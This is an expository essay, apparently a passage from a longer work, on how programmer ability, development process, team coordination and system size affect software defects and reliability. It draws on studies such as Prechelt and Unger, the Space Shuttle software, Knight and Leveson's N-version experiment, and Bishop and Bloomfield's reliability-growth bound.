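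Paulk found that degrees, years of experience, the number of languages people knew and the share of their time they spent programming had no significant effect. Shrikanth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about years of experience, but they used records from the same course, so their result is not independent confirmation. Program size had a weak effect, but the programs ranged only from about 25 to a little over 300 lines, so this is almost no evidence about programs of a million lines.

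Early results also predicted later ones poorly. People's averages on the first three programs accounted for no more than about 8% of the variation in their defects on the ninth and tenth. Discipline may have reduced the differences between people, or three short programs may be too few to measure ability. Nichols's finding that half of the variation in effort was within individuals makes the second explanation very plausible.

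### A comparison with people who had not taken the course

Prechelt and Unger (1999), in *A controlled experiment on the effects of PSP training*, included the comparison group that the course records lack. They gave the same task to 50 students at the University of Karlsruhe. Thirty had just taken the Personal Software Process (PSP) course, and most of the other 20 had taken an advanced Java course instead. The task was to write a program that turned telephone numbers into words, using a dictionary and awkward rules about when a digit could stand for itself. The program needed only about 150 statements, but students took between 3 and 50 hours to write it. Anyone whose program passed an automatic test earned 50 German marks, minus 10 for each failed attempt.

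The results supported the claims that the course improves reliability and planning, but the gains were much smaller than its advocates had led people to expect. The clearest benefit was that the trained group varied less than the others on most measures. The typical untrained student finished sooner than the typical trained one, but the slowest students were also untrained, which made the untrained group's average time slightly longer. Lower variation helps when a project can't finish until its slowest member does.

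Trained students also had a better idea of how good their programs were. On ordinary inputs, more than half of them estimated their program's reliability to within about 0.15%. On difficult inputs, most people in both groups overestimated it. The untrained group overestimated it by more, because many of its programs handled those inputs badly.

The students had chosen their own courses, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Four of the untrained volunteers were very capable students who had come to prove that the training made no difference. Their results would have made the course look less useful than it was. But everybody in the trained group had finished a demanding course, which selects for persistence.

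Prechelt and Unger also doubted that everyone who learns the methods goes on using them. After teaching about a hundred students, they guessed that a third would use the techniques regularly in later work, and that another third seemed unable to keep up the self-control required. If they were right, the experiment measured the effect of teaching discipline to everyone, and the effect on people who practise it could be larger. Discipline would also be partly an ability, which would make it harder to compare process with talent, because an organisation that insists on strict methods may be selecting people who can stand them.

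Prechelt, an able programmer, used these methods to write the reference solution, which was a very small program. He spent 126 minutes on the design, 93 minutes reviewing it, and about two hours on everything else. He made 19 mistakes in the design, of which the review caught 11, and 6 more while coding. He removed all 25 before he first ran the program. It worked the first time, and nobody ever found a defect in it, although several participants insisted that it must be wrong when their own programs gave different results.

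### Teaching developers about their own mistakes

Most programmers never take such a course, and few companies would ask them to log every mistake. A company might get some of the benefit by showing developers what they tend to get wrong. *Learning from Past Mistakes* tested this at a large firm that makes web systems for governments, banks and hospitals.

The firm had years of records of fixed defects and had hardly used them. The author, who was working there as a consultant, analysed 374 of the defects. For 68% of them, the engineer who fixed the defect had recorded the kind of human error that caused it. The author used language models to infer the error for the rest and checked the results. An independent manager who classified a sample without seeing the original labels agreed with 80% of them. Developers then received private messages about their most common type of error. One message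 warned a developer about assuming that a required record would already be in the database.

For the 19 developers with enough work to compare, defects fell from 0.42 per completed task in the three months before the messages to 0.34 in the three months after. Defects per hour worked fell by a similar proportion, and 16 of the 19 improved. If each person had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least 16 would improve only about once in 450 tries, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement.

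The messages may not have caused the drop in defects. The firm changed its reviews and testing at the same time, the developers were gaining experience, and the systems were maturing. The study had no control group, and the numbers per person were small, with one typical developer going from 10 defects to 8. The paper therefore describes the result as a "tentative temporal association".

The breakdown by type of error is weaker evidence than it first appears. The entire improvement came from the types of error that the messages had mentioned, which fell from 0.22 to 0.14 per task, while all other errors stayed at 0.20. That is what one would expect if the messages worked, but those errors would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The messages picked out whatever each developer had been getting wrong most often, and part of any unusually high count is bad luck that won't be repeated. A fairer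 test would identify every developer's most common error and then send messages to only half of the developers.

The firm promised not to use the records in pay or promotion decisions, though a few senior managers could still link them to names. Paulk explains that firms make such promises because people who expect their defect counts to affect their pay have a motive to hide defects, which makes the data useless for prevention.

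### Process in whole organisations

Hewlett-Packard's experience suggests that orderly methods mostly remove trivial defects and leave the dangerous ones. The company set out to cut both its defect density after release and its number of serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, density had fallen by a factor of six, but critical and serious defects had fallen by a factor of only two and a half, so they made up a larger share of the total.

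Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, report this case and then give better evidence for the opposite conclusion. They studied an inventory system of 7.7 million lines, which one firm built through a series of projects over 20 years as it rose from the bottom level of the Capability Maturity Model to the top. The firm's staff had rated the severity of 7,545 defects, so the researchers could estimate how likely a defect was to be serious at each level, allowing for the size, complexity and clarity of each project.

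Defects were significantly less likely to be severe at the higher levels. The benefit was greater for large or complex projects and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. Both patterns make sense. A few people can keep a simple project in their heads, but in a complicated one they need written designs and reviews to catch conflicts between parts. If nobody knows what the customer wants, though, reviewers have nothing reliable to compare the design with.

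Harter and colleagues cite earlier work by Jones that helps to explain why severity fell. Jones found that the most severe errors generally came from requirements and the next most severe from design, while coding mistakes tended to be less serious. The higher levels of the model require reviews of requirements and designs, where the worst defects begin. A company that only tightened its code reviews might see a result more like Hewlett-Packard's.

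Studying one system in one firm removes many differences between companies that would confuse the comparison. But as the firm's level rose over the years, its staff also got to know the system better and their tools improved. These changes may explain some of the improvement that the study attributes to process.

### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The program that flew the Space Shuttle is the strongest case for what process can achieve. *They Write the Right Stuff*, Charles Fishman's 1996 article in Fast Company, reports that the program had about 420,000 lines. The last three versions had one known error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. Fishman estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000.

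The group that wrote the space shuttle's onboard software worked first for IBM and by 1996 for Lockheed Martin. It was among the first organisations to reach the top level of the Capability Maturity Model. Developers inspected one another's code, and a separate team of testers competed with them to find errors first. The group kept a history of every line and every error. When someone found an error, the group also asked which step had let it through and looked for others that might have got through the same way. Fishman reports that the group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before it delivered the software to NASA.

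The physicist Richard Feynman, who examined the Shuttle programme after the Challenger disaster of 1986, harshly criticised how NASA's managers judged the risks of the engines and booster rockets, but he admired the software checks. He wrote that the independent testers treated any error they found as very serious, and that this had happened only about six times.

The Shuttle software's error rate is remarkable, but dividing errors by the program's full length can exaggerate it, because each version reused nearly all of the previous one, which had already flown. One error in 420,000 lines is 0.0024 per KLOC, about 400 times better than the one per KLOC that Humphrey gives for organisations on the top level. An upgrade that let the Shuttle navigate by satellite changed only 6,366 lines. One error in a change of that size would be about 0.16 per KLOC, some six times better than Humphrey's figure.

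The software also had dangerous defects. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who chaired an official review of its development in the early 1990s, later wrote that engineers had found 16 errors in released versions, each of which could have destroyed the vehicle or killed the crew. Eight were in code used on flights. They never caused a failure because no crew met the conditions that would have triggered them. Careful testing had made such conditions rare, but luck probably helped too.

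All of this took more time and money than a company selling a phone app could afford. In 1996 the group had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 a year for every line of code. If it had been that size since the first flight in 1981, it would have put in about 3,900 person-years by 1996, or more than nine for every thousand lines. That is a rough estimate, because staffing changed and much of the work went into preparing individual missions. About a third of the work on a change came before anyone wrote code.

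Fishman's account suggests that the group tried not to depend on exceptional people. Its managers did not want star programmers, and they designed the work so that it didn't rely on any one person. Most of the staff kept ordinary office hours. But nobody seems to have measured their ability, so the case can't show that average programmers would have done as well. The staff were professional engineers hired by a leading computer company for work on which lives depended, and many stayed for years, learning one program in extraordinary detail. Anyone who hated working by strict rules could leave. If only a third of trained programmers keep up such habits, as Prechelt and Unger guessed, selection for people willing to work this way may have mattered more than selection for brilliance.

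The group also had unusually stable and detailed requirements. It had one customer, one type of vehicle and computers that stayed the same for years at a time. NASA's engineers knew in detail what the software had to do, and the group made no change until both sides had agreed to it in writing. The specification ran to 40,000 pages, roughly one for every ten lines of code. For the satellite navigation upgrade, it was 2,500 pages, or one for every two and a half lines. Another company could copy the inspections and error records fairly easily, but few companies have a customer who knows exactly what it wants and will help write such a detailed specification before seeing any code.

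## How individual ability carries over to teams

Knuth and Bernstein could each keep a whole program in mind, but nobody in the 260-person Shuttle group could know what everyone else was doing. The quality of a team's software therefore depends on how well its members coordinate their work, as well as on their individual ability.

### Why larger teams lose some of their members' ability

Ten people can reap a field of wheat in about a tenth of the time it would take one, because they hardly need to talk. Programmers do need to talk. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained what this costs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Part of the cost is training. Somebody has to teach each new member the technology, the aims and the plan, so this part grows in proportion to the size of the team. Coordination grows faster. If every member has to coordinate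 with every other, a team of n people contains this many pairs:

**pairs = n(n − 1)/2**

A team of 5 has 10 pairs of people, and a team of 50 has 1,225. If each pair needed half an hour a week to coordinate, each person would spend two hours a week coordinating in the team of 5 and 24.5 hours in the team of 50, which is well over half of a normal working week.

Ability reduces the need for coordination if it allows a team to be smaller. Ten programmers who can do the work of twenty have 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, instead of 190. This gives fast programmers an advantage that doesn't show up when researchers test people one at a time.

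Able programmers help much less if they join a project late. Brooks stated this as a law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He gives the example of a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. They reach the first of four milestones after two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain and the deadline is two months away, so the manager adds two people. The newcomers need training, "however competent and however quickly recruited". One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people do the planned work. At the end of the third month, at least seven person-months remain for five people to do in one month.

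Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM calls it a definition of bad management and argues that a competent manager can improve a project by adding people. The two views are compatible if the manager adds people early enough and plans for their training.

There is some evidence that planning matters. In *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality*, Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011) followed a Cisco networking product for five years, while 244 to 390 people at a time were changing its code. They compared the team's size and growth with the number of failures per hour that customers experienced 4 to 12 months later. Quality was better after periods with more people and more newcomers, but worse after periods when the intake of newcomers was accelerating. The team grew while the product matured, so growth may not have caused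 the improvement. It is harder to explain the effect of accelerating growth by the product's maturing. That result fits Brooks's account, since a team can get used to training four new people every month, but less easily to training more each month. However, it comes from one product and shows only a correlation.

Teams can avoid most of the coordination by dividing a program into modules. If 50 people form ten teams of five, and one person from each team deals with the other teams, 145 pairs of people have to coordinate (100 within teams and 45 between them) instead of 1,225. This works when the teams can agree early on what data the modules will exchange, and when nobody needs to know how another team's module does its job. Developers working on a shop's checkout page, for example, can pass an address and a message to the email module without knowing how it sends the email.

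Dividing work into separate modules doesn't work when a requirement affects every module at once, as speed, security and timing often do, or when the agreement between the teams keeps changing. Brooks concluded that the number of independent subtasks limits how many people a project can use. Too much separation may also do harm. In the Cisco data, quality was worse after periods when developers shared code mostly with their own department.

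Actual losses seem to be milder than the count of pairs suggests. *Big Data = Big Insights* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) analysed 201 open-source projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. Among teams whose members had edited the code of the same number of colleagues and had worked equally often on other people's code, doubling the team's size went with 22–30% less output per member. If that held across the whole range, a team of 50 would produce between 3 and 4.5 times as much as a team of 5.

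Gote and colleagues measured output by the size of code changes, so the study provides no information about defects. Large open-source projects attract many volunteers who fix one small thing and leave, which lowers the average output per member without slowing anybody down. Output per member varied enormously between small teams, so team size is far from the only factor.

### Skill and contact within teams

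Few studies have measured the skill of a whole team and compared it with the quality of the team's software. *The Effects of Development Team Skill on Software Product Quality*, by Beaver and Guy Schiavone, did so for 26 small NASA projects, each with one to four developers and lasting three or four months. The researchers used developers' answers to a questionnaire to rate them on a four-level scale in the requirements, design and programming phases. The table shows how the share of a team at each level correlated with the share of its code units that evaluators found adequate. A positive number means that teams with a larger share of people at that level tended to write better code.

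| Skill level | Requirements | Design | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.76 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Teams with more skilled members wrote better code, and skill at requirements mattered at least as much as skill at programming. Surprisingly, having people at level 2 in design and programming was associated with worse code than having complete beginners. Beaver suggests that managers recognise beginners and give them easy work, but give people with basic competence an equal share of the hard work. Only the highest skill level had a clearly positive correlation with the completeness of the finished product in all three phases, perhaps because a project needs one experienced leader who notices what is missing.

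With only 26 projects, a correlation weaker than about 0.39 could easily be chance, and all the positive correlations for completeness were weaker than that. The shares in each column must also add up to one, so a team with a larger share of people at level 2 has a smaller share at levels 3 and 4. In teams this small, the same people probably worked on several phases, so it is hard to say which skill helped. The study supports the common-sense view that skilled teams do better, but it can't prove that skill was the cause and provides little evidence about large teams.

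Datta (2017), in *How does developer interaction relate to software quality*, studied larger teams. The data covered 71 teams and more than 900 developers, who worked on one industrial product for over five years. Datta counted two developers as in contact if they had commented on the same piece of work, and calculated two main measures for each team. Connection was the average number of colleagues a member was in contact with. Clustering was the share of a member's contacts who were also in contact with each other, so it was high in tightly knit groups.

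Datta found more defects in teams with more connection and fewer in teams with more clustering. The first result contradicted Datta's expectation that more contact would mean fewer defects. The analysis allowed for the age of the system, the distance between time zones, experience and several other factors. Together these explained 62% of the variation in defects, and adding the measures of contact raised this to 80%.

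The connection result may mostly reflect team size. Datta left team size and workload out of the analysis because they correlated so strongly with connection (0.83 and 0.77). The outcome was the total number of defects rather than defects per KLOC. A large team that writes a lot of code will have more contacts and more defects even if each line is as good as a small team's, and Datta acknowledges this interpretation. Size could also explain the clustering result, because if two teams have the same average number of contacts, the smaller one will usually be more tightly knit.

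The study also can't show that contact matters more than ability, because its measures of ability were weak. Datta estimated experience from how many pieces of work each developer owned, and familiarity from how many releases they had commented on. There were only three releases, so familiarity could hardly vary. A direct test would give similar tasks to teams of known ability and vary how much their members had to coordinate.

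### Knowing the code

Part of a programmer's ability is knowledge of a particular piece of code, which doesn't transfer when the programmer moves to another team. In *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, Rahman and Devanbu (2011) traced who had written the lines that developers changed to fix bugs. In a review of the study, *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, Aranda (2011) explains that developers' general experience in the project was unrelated to the rate at which they introduced defects, but developers with more experience of the particular file introduced fewer.

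Rahman and Devanbu also found that faulty code was more often the work of one person than of several. This appears to contradict a study of Windows Vista and Windows 7 by Christian Bird and colleagues, which Wilson (2011) reviewed in *Don't Touch My Code!*. Bird's team found that a component's failures were related to how many people with little expertise had worked on it and how much of the work its main author had done. Many developers take this to mean that each component should have a strong owner.

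Both findings can be true. Bird's team studied whole components, and Rahman and Devanbu studied the few lines that turned out to be wrong. A component may benefit from having one person who understands it, while the riskiest individual change is one that a newcomer to the file makes alone. Rahman and Devanbu recommend checking such changes with particular care.

Neither study can establish cause. Managers may assign many people to a component because it is already in trouble, and the person who knows a file best may also get to choose the easiest changes. Counting authors also misses reviewers. *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016), from It Will Never Work in Theory, describes a study of two large open-source systems in which 67–86% of the developers who contributed to a module had reviewed other people's changes but written none themselves. The number of authors a fragment has therefore doesn't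 show how many people read it carefully.

### Organisation and failures in Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested whether a company's structure could predict which parts of a program would fail. They used 3,404 compiled files from Windows Vista, containing more than 50 million lines of code. For each file, they calculated eight measures from Microsoft's staff records and code-change history. These included how many engineers had edited the file, how many of those engineers had since left, how many times the file had been edited, and how many parts of the company had each made more than a tenth of the edits. Another measure was the level in the hierarchy of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made three quarters of the edits.

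The researchers built a statistical model from two thirds of the files and used it to predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random divisions of the files. The table compares the results with those of models based on more traditional measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that the model flagged.

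| Basis of prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Staff and editing records predicted failures better than the complexity of the code did, but this doesn't show that reorganising the company would have prevented the failures. A file that causes trouble attracts more engineers, edits and departments, so the trouble may have come first. Two of the eight measures, the number of edits and of engineers, partly describe how much work a file needed rather than how the company had organised that work. The study also didn't measure the engineers' ability, so it can't show whether structure mattered more than ability.

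It does show how few of the engineers working on a file in a large company can have prior experience with it. On average, 31 engineers worked on each file that had existed in earlier versions of Windows, and only two of them had worked on the same file for the previous release, Windows Server 2003. If Rahman and Devanbu are right about the value of knowing a file, the other 29 were at a disadvantage regardless of their ability.

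Physical distance between teammates seems to affect software quality less than people expect. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, found that developers on two Microsoft projects held different opinions about whether spreading a team across several locations harmed quality. The records showed very little effect in both projects.

### When able people make the same mistakes

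Even people who work separately can make mistakes in the same places, because they find the same things difficult. Engineers of safety-critical systems have studied this closely, since some of them hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program. All the versions run at once and vote on each answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that if three versions contain different mistakes, two can outvote the one that is wrong.

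If three versions fail independently and each gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. Voting would then make the system over 300 times as reliable as a single version.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version then went through a million automated tests. The versions were individually extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence for this problem.

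This can happen even if the programmers don't copy from each other, because inputs, like defects, vary in difficulty, and most people may overlook the same unusual case. Suppose that only 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but at least two of the three fail together on about 280 inputs in a million, instead of the 3 expected if failures were independent. Voting then makes the system about 3.6 times as reliable, which is useful but far less than 300 times.

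The same thing happens when a team adds a second reviewer. Suppose a program has 100 defects and an able reviewer finds 80 of them. The table shows how many of the remaining 20 a second reviewer would find, depending on how strongly the two reviewers' misses are correlated. A correlation of 0 means they miss defects independently, and 1 means they miss exactly the same ones.

| Second reviewer, working alone, would find | Correlation of misses | New defects found | Defects left |
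|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of the 100 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 80 of the 100 | 0.25 | 12 | 8 |
| 80 of the 100 | 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 80 of the 100 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 of the 100 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

A correlation of 0.25 between reviewers' misses is realistic, since the figures for people reading code in the railway signalling experiment by Littlewood and colleagues imply about 0.26. With a correlation of 0.25, adding an equally able second reviewer leaves twice as many defects as it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent. A clearly weaker second reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's would do just as well, and would do better if the correlation between the able reviewers were 0.5.

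A manager who already has one excellent reviewer may therefore gain more by adding someone with a different background than by adding a second, similar reviewer. Even then, no two reviewers are completely independent, because both read the same specification and find the same passages confusing. Hiring only the best people would not necessarily solve this problem either. They would probably avoid most of the scattered mistakes, so the remaining ones would tend to be those that nearly everybody makes.

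Some supporters of multiple versions attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that the experiment tested only whether failures were statistically independent, and did not show that extra versions were useless. The original advice was to use the method with care and to include shared errors in any estimate of its reliability. Redundancy still helps in both examples above. Voting removes almost three quarters of the failures, and the second able reviewer finds 8 of the remaining 20 defects even at a correlation of 0.5.

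Three versions of a program cost roughly three times as much as one, and the same money could pay for much more testing of a single version. Whether redundancy is worth the cost depends on how far failures overlap in the system at hand, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* also argues. A team can't know this overlap in advance. A second reviewer is much cheaper than a second program, so the case for extra reviewers is stronger.

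### Which tasks depend on the best, the average or the weakest member

Hiring one brilliant person helps most with problems where a single success is enough. In Jørgensen's data, 15 of 100 professionals solved the hardest task, so a random five would have had about a 56% chance of including someone who could solve it. Adding more people who couldn't would not have helped. Deciding how to divide the software into modules is probably similar, because one person can do it for everyone. The same is probably true of finding an obscure defect, if the person who finds it can convince the others.

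Most of the code in a large system is more routine, and everyone writes some of it. Their defects add up, so the total depends on their average injection rate, weighted by how much each person writes. If five average programmers write equal amounts, replacing one with someone who never makes a mistake cuts injected defects by only a fifth. To reduce defects further, the perfect programmer would have to write more of the program or improve the others' work.

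The weakest member matters most when every part has to be right. Suppose ten people each write one module of a system, and a serious defect in any module lets an attacker in. Nine of them have a 99% chance of avoiding such a defect, and the tenth has an 80% chance. The whole system then has about a 73% chance of being safe. Making the nine strong programmers perfect would raise this only to 80%, while bringing the weak one up to their standard would raise it to 90%. Beaver's finding about people at level 2 fits this pattern, if those people were getting work that was too hard for them.

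Managers can partly control which of these situations they face. They can give the weakest programmer a module where defects would do little harm, or have the strongest programmer review the weakest one's code. A good reviewer can make up for a weak programmer, but only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistake.

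## Why large systems keep failing after most defects are gone

Skilled programmers, strict checks and good coordination reduce the number of defects in a program, but a large program can keep failing after its developers have removed nearly all of them. Size causes this in three ways. More code contains more defects, even if each line is just as good. The parts of a large system also affect one another in ways that none of their developers planned. And many defects cause failures so rarely that no practical amount of testing will find them.

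### More code at the same quality

If defect density stays the same, a program ten times as long has ten times as many defects. Developer ability can offset only part of this increase. By Humphrey's figures, the best tenth of developers introduce about a quarter as many defects per line as the average developer. With the same checks, a team of such developers could write a program about four times as long as an average team's before it had as many defects.

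Density might also rise with size, because a long module is harder to understand than a short one. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, tested this on 140 modules from one release of a large telephone switching system and 246 from the next, nearly all under 5,000 lines long. Longer modules tended to have somewhat more faults before release, but length did not predict faults per line, either before or after release. Some earlier studies had suggested the opposite, that large modules have fewer faults per line. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report that the switching data supported neither view.

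*A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the study on five releases of an Ericsson mobile telephone switching system. The table shows the faults found per thousand lines of code (KLOC) in modules of different lengths.

| Module length | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 |
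|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 KLOC | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.50 | 4.78 |
| 5–10 KLOC | 2.97 | 3.59 | 2.94 | 2.45 | 5.22 |
| 10–15 KLOC | 3.07 | 2.62 | 1.93 | 1.41 | 7.40 |
| 15–20 KLOC | 3.41 | 2.03 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 6.50 |
| Over 20 KLOC | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 1.04 |

The longest modules had the lowest fault density in four of the five releases, and the exception is based on only three modules. This doesn't mean long modules are safer. The researchers left out modules with no reported faults, so any 500-line module they counted had a density of at least 2 faults per KLOC. They also seem to have divided the faults by a module's whole length, so a small change to a long module would appear to have a very low fault density, as it did in the Space Shuttle software.

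So there is no good evidence that defect density rises with module length, and it is reasonable to assume constant density for modules. But these studies compared modules within one system. A system ten times as large might still be more than ten times as bad if the worst defects arise between modules.

### Defects between the parts

Ericsson's product had more than 1,000 modules, which can form about 500,000 pairs. Most pairs don't interact, and good designers try to keep it that way, but the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of modules. The number of possible combinations of settings grows even faster. Ten on-off settings allow 1,024 combinations, and 30 allow more than a billion. A programmer can understand their own module and still be wrong about what another module will send it, or when.

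Fenton and Ohlsson's data give a little support to the idea that connections between modules matter. A standard measure of complexity, which counts the independent paths through a module's code, predicted faults no better than the module's length did. Measures that included the signals passing between modules did slightly better.

Engineers in other fields can often allow for unforeseen conditions by adding a safety margin. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 39, but a program that handles 40 orders correctly may still crash on 39, because a small change in input can completely change its behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that most software failures result from particular combinations of events rather than from excessive stress that engineers could measure and allow for.

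Large systems can still be very reliable if they recover from failures. Kuhn (1997) describes telephone switches that ran several million lines of code. AT&T expected each one to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. The switches had spare hardware and a great deal of software to detect and recover from errors, so a defect in one part didn't have to stop calls.

But recovery software can have defects too, and it connects parts that would otherwise be separate. On 15 January 1990, an AT&T switch restarted after a minor fault and sent messages to neighbouring switches that it was working again. A defect in the recovery software made some of them restart as well, which spread the problem further. Much of the company's long-distance network was down for about nine hours. Until that day, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the American switches had reportedly met their target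 of no more than three minutes' downtime a year.

### Defects that almost never cause a failure

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis of how often individual defects in the company's large software products had caused failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the defects each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Adams could measure such low rates because IBM had so many customers. If 5,000 machines each run a program for a year, that adds up to 5,000 years of use.

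A test team with one machine would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of encountering any given one of these defects in a year. A program with 1,000 of them would fail because of them about once every five years, which most users would accept. But if 10,000 customers ran it, they would report about 2,000 such failures a year. A program that seems reliable to each customer can therefore seem full of bugs to support staff.

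Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing defects after release came from fixing the few that caused frequent failures, which users encountered early. Because fixes sometimes introduce new defects, Adams suggested that the typical customer using long-established code should usually wait for a problem to occur rather than install every available fix.

These data are old and cover one company. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but adds that it is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software. IBM had usage records because it charged customers for machine time. Most later researchers know how many faults users reported but not how many hours of use it took to find them.

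The remaining defects are hard to locate. In Fenton and Ohlsson's system, a tenth of the modules contained at least 80% of the faults found after release. The Shape of Code's *Percentage of methods containing no reported faults* suggests that this kind of pattern arises because computers spend most of their time running a small part of the code, so users find the mistakes there. Researchers often attribute it instead to a few badly written modules.

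Testers can also miss defects that are less rare than Adams's. *Five Nine Problems* describes code its author wrote that failed whenever a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from the input, came out as zero. This happened for one input in 65,536. A colleague missed the defect in review, and limited testing with random inputs didn't find it either. Testers would have needed almost 200,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of catching it. The code failed within an hour of going into service, because at 18 requests a second, a system handles 65,536 in about an hour.

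### How reliability improves with use

If developers fix each defect when it first causes a failure, the defects that cause failures most often disappear early and the program becomes more reliable. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield worked out the highest failure rate the remaining defects can cause, using only the number of defects at the start and how long people have used the program.

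Suppose that a defect causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it has caused none after t hours, and so is still in the program, is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The failure rate that developers should expect from it at that point is its rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there:

**expected contribution = λ × e^(−λt)**

The table applies this to three defects after 10,000 hours of use.

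| Average time between failures | Chance that the defect remains | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 36.8 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1.0 |

The frequent defect has almost certainly gone, and the rare one hardly ever matters. The most troublesome defect is the one in the middle. To find the worst possible value of λ, differentiate the expression with respect to λ, which gives e^(−λt) × (1 − λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t, so the worst defect is one that fails on average once in the time that has already passed. Putting λ = 1/t back into the expression gives a contribution of 1/(e·t). No defect can contribute more than this, whatever its failure rate, so a program that started with N defects has an expected failure rate of at most:

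**failure rate ≤ N/(e·t)**

A program that started with 100 defects and has run for 10,000 hours should therefore fail at most 100/(2.718 × 10,000) = 0.0037 times an hour, or about once every 272 hours. The limit would be half as high if the program had either started with 50 defects or run for 20,000 hours.

Ability and hours of use can therefore substitute for each other. A team that leaves a quarter as many defects reaches a given limit after a quarter as many hours. An average team can reach the same limit if its program gets four times as much use, which can be spread across many copies. A thousand copies running constantly accumulate 10,000 hours of use in ten hours, although developers can rarely find and distribute fixes that quickly. A popular program by an average team may well become more reliable than a brilliant team's program that few people use.

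This improvement depends on users suffering the failures that reveal each defect to developers. That is acceptable if the failure is a garbled page or a lost hour of work. If the first failure could kill somebody, the team has to remove the defect before anyone relies on the program, so time in use can't replace ability or checking.

Each doubling of running time also takes twice as long as the last. On one machine, going from 10,000 hours to 20,000 takes more than a year, and the next doubling takes more than two years.

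The formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate is usually lower. The program would reach the limit only if every defect had the same failure rate, 1/t. If the defects' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the program's true rate is about a quarter of the limit. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the formula with records from a telephone exchange system, assuming that the system had started with 175 faults, 50% more than anyone had found. The average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum.

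Doubling the time doesn't always halve the actual failure rate either. Adams's data suggest that it roughly does in large systems, where the chance of failure fell in proportion to 1/t. But in Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, reliability improved more slowly. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose only 3.6-fold. By Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, that program must have started with at least 190 defects, so after 130 failures it probably still had dozens left.

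### When more time does not help

The formula assumes that people keep using the program in the same way. If their use changes, they may reach defects that earlier use could not have revealed, and the earlier operating time doesn't count for those defects. This happened to qmail when machines with far more memory became common. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its hidden faults changed. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that such changes average out eventually, but in two of their data sets the program was sometimes less reliable than the formula allowed, probably because its use varied.

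The formula also assumes that developers fix a defect as soon as it causes a failure. If they need to see five failures to work out the cause, the limit is five times as high. Many users never report a failure, which has a similar effect.

New code is probably the main reason large systems keep failing in practice. Suppose the program with 100 original defects has run for 10,000 hours, and its developers then release an update with ten new defects. After another 100 hours, the new defects could together cause up to 10/(2.718 × 100) = 0.037 failures an hour, ten times as many as all the old ones could. If the developers release an update every month, their newest code never runs long enough to become reliable. Knuth avoided this with TeX by refusing to add features.

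### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Some systems need to be far more reliable than anything discussed so far. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose computers only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. An airliner has several critical systems, so the total risk would be higher.

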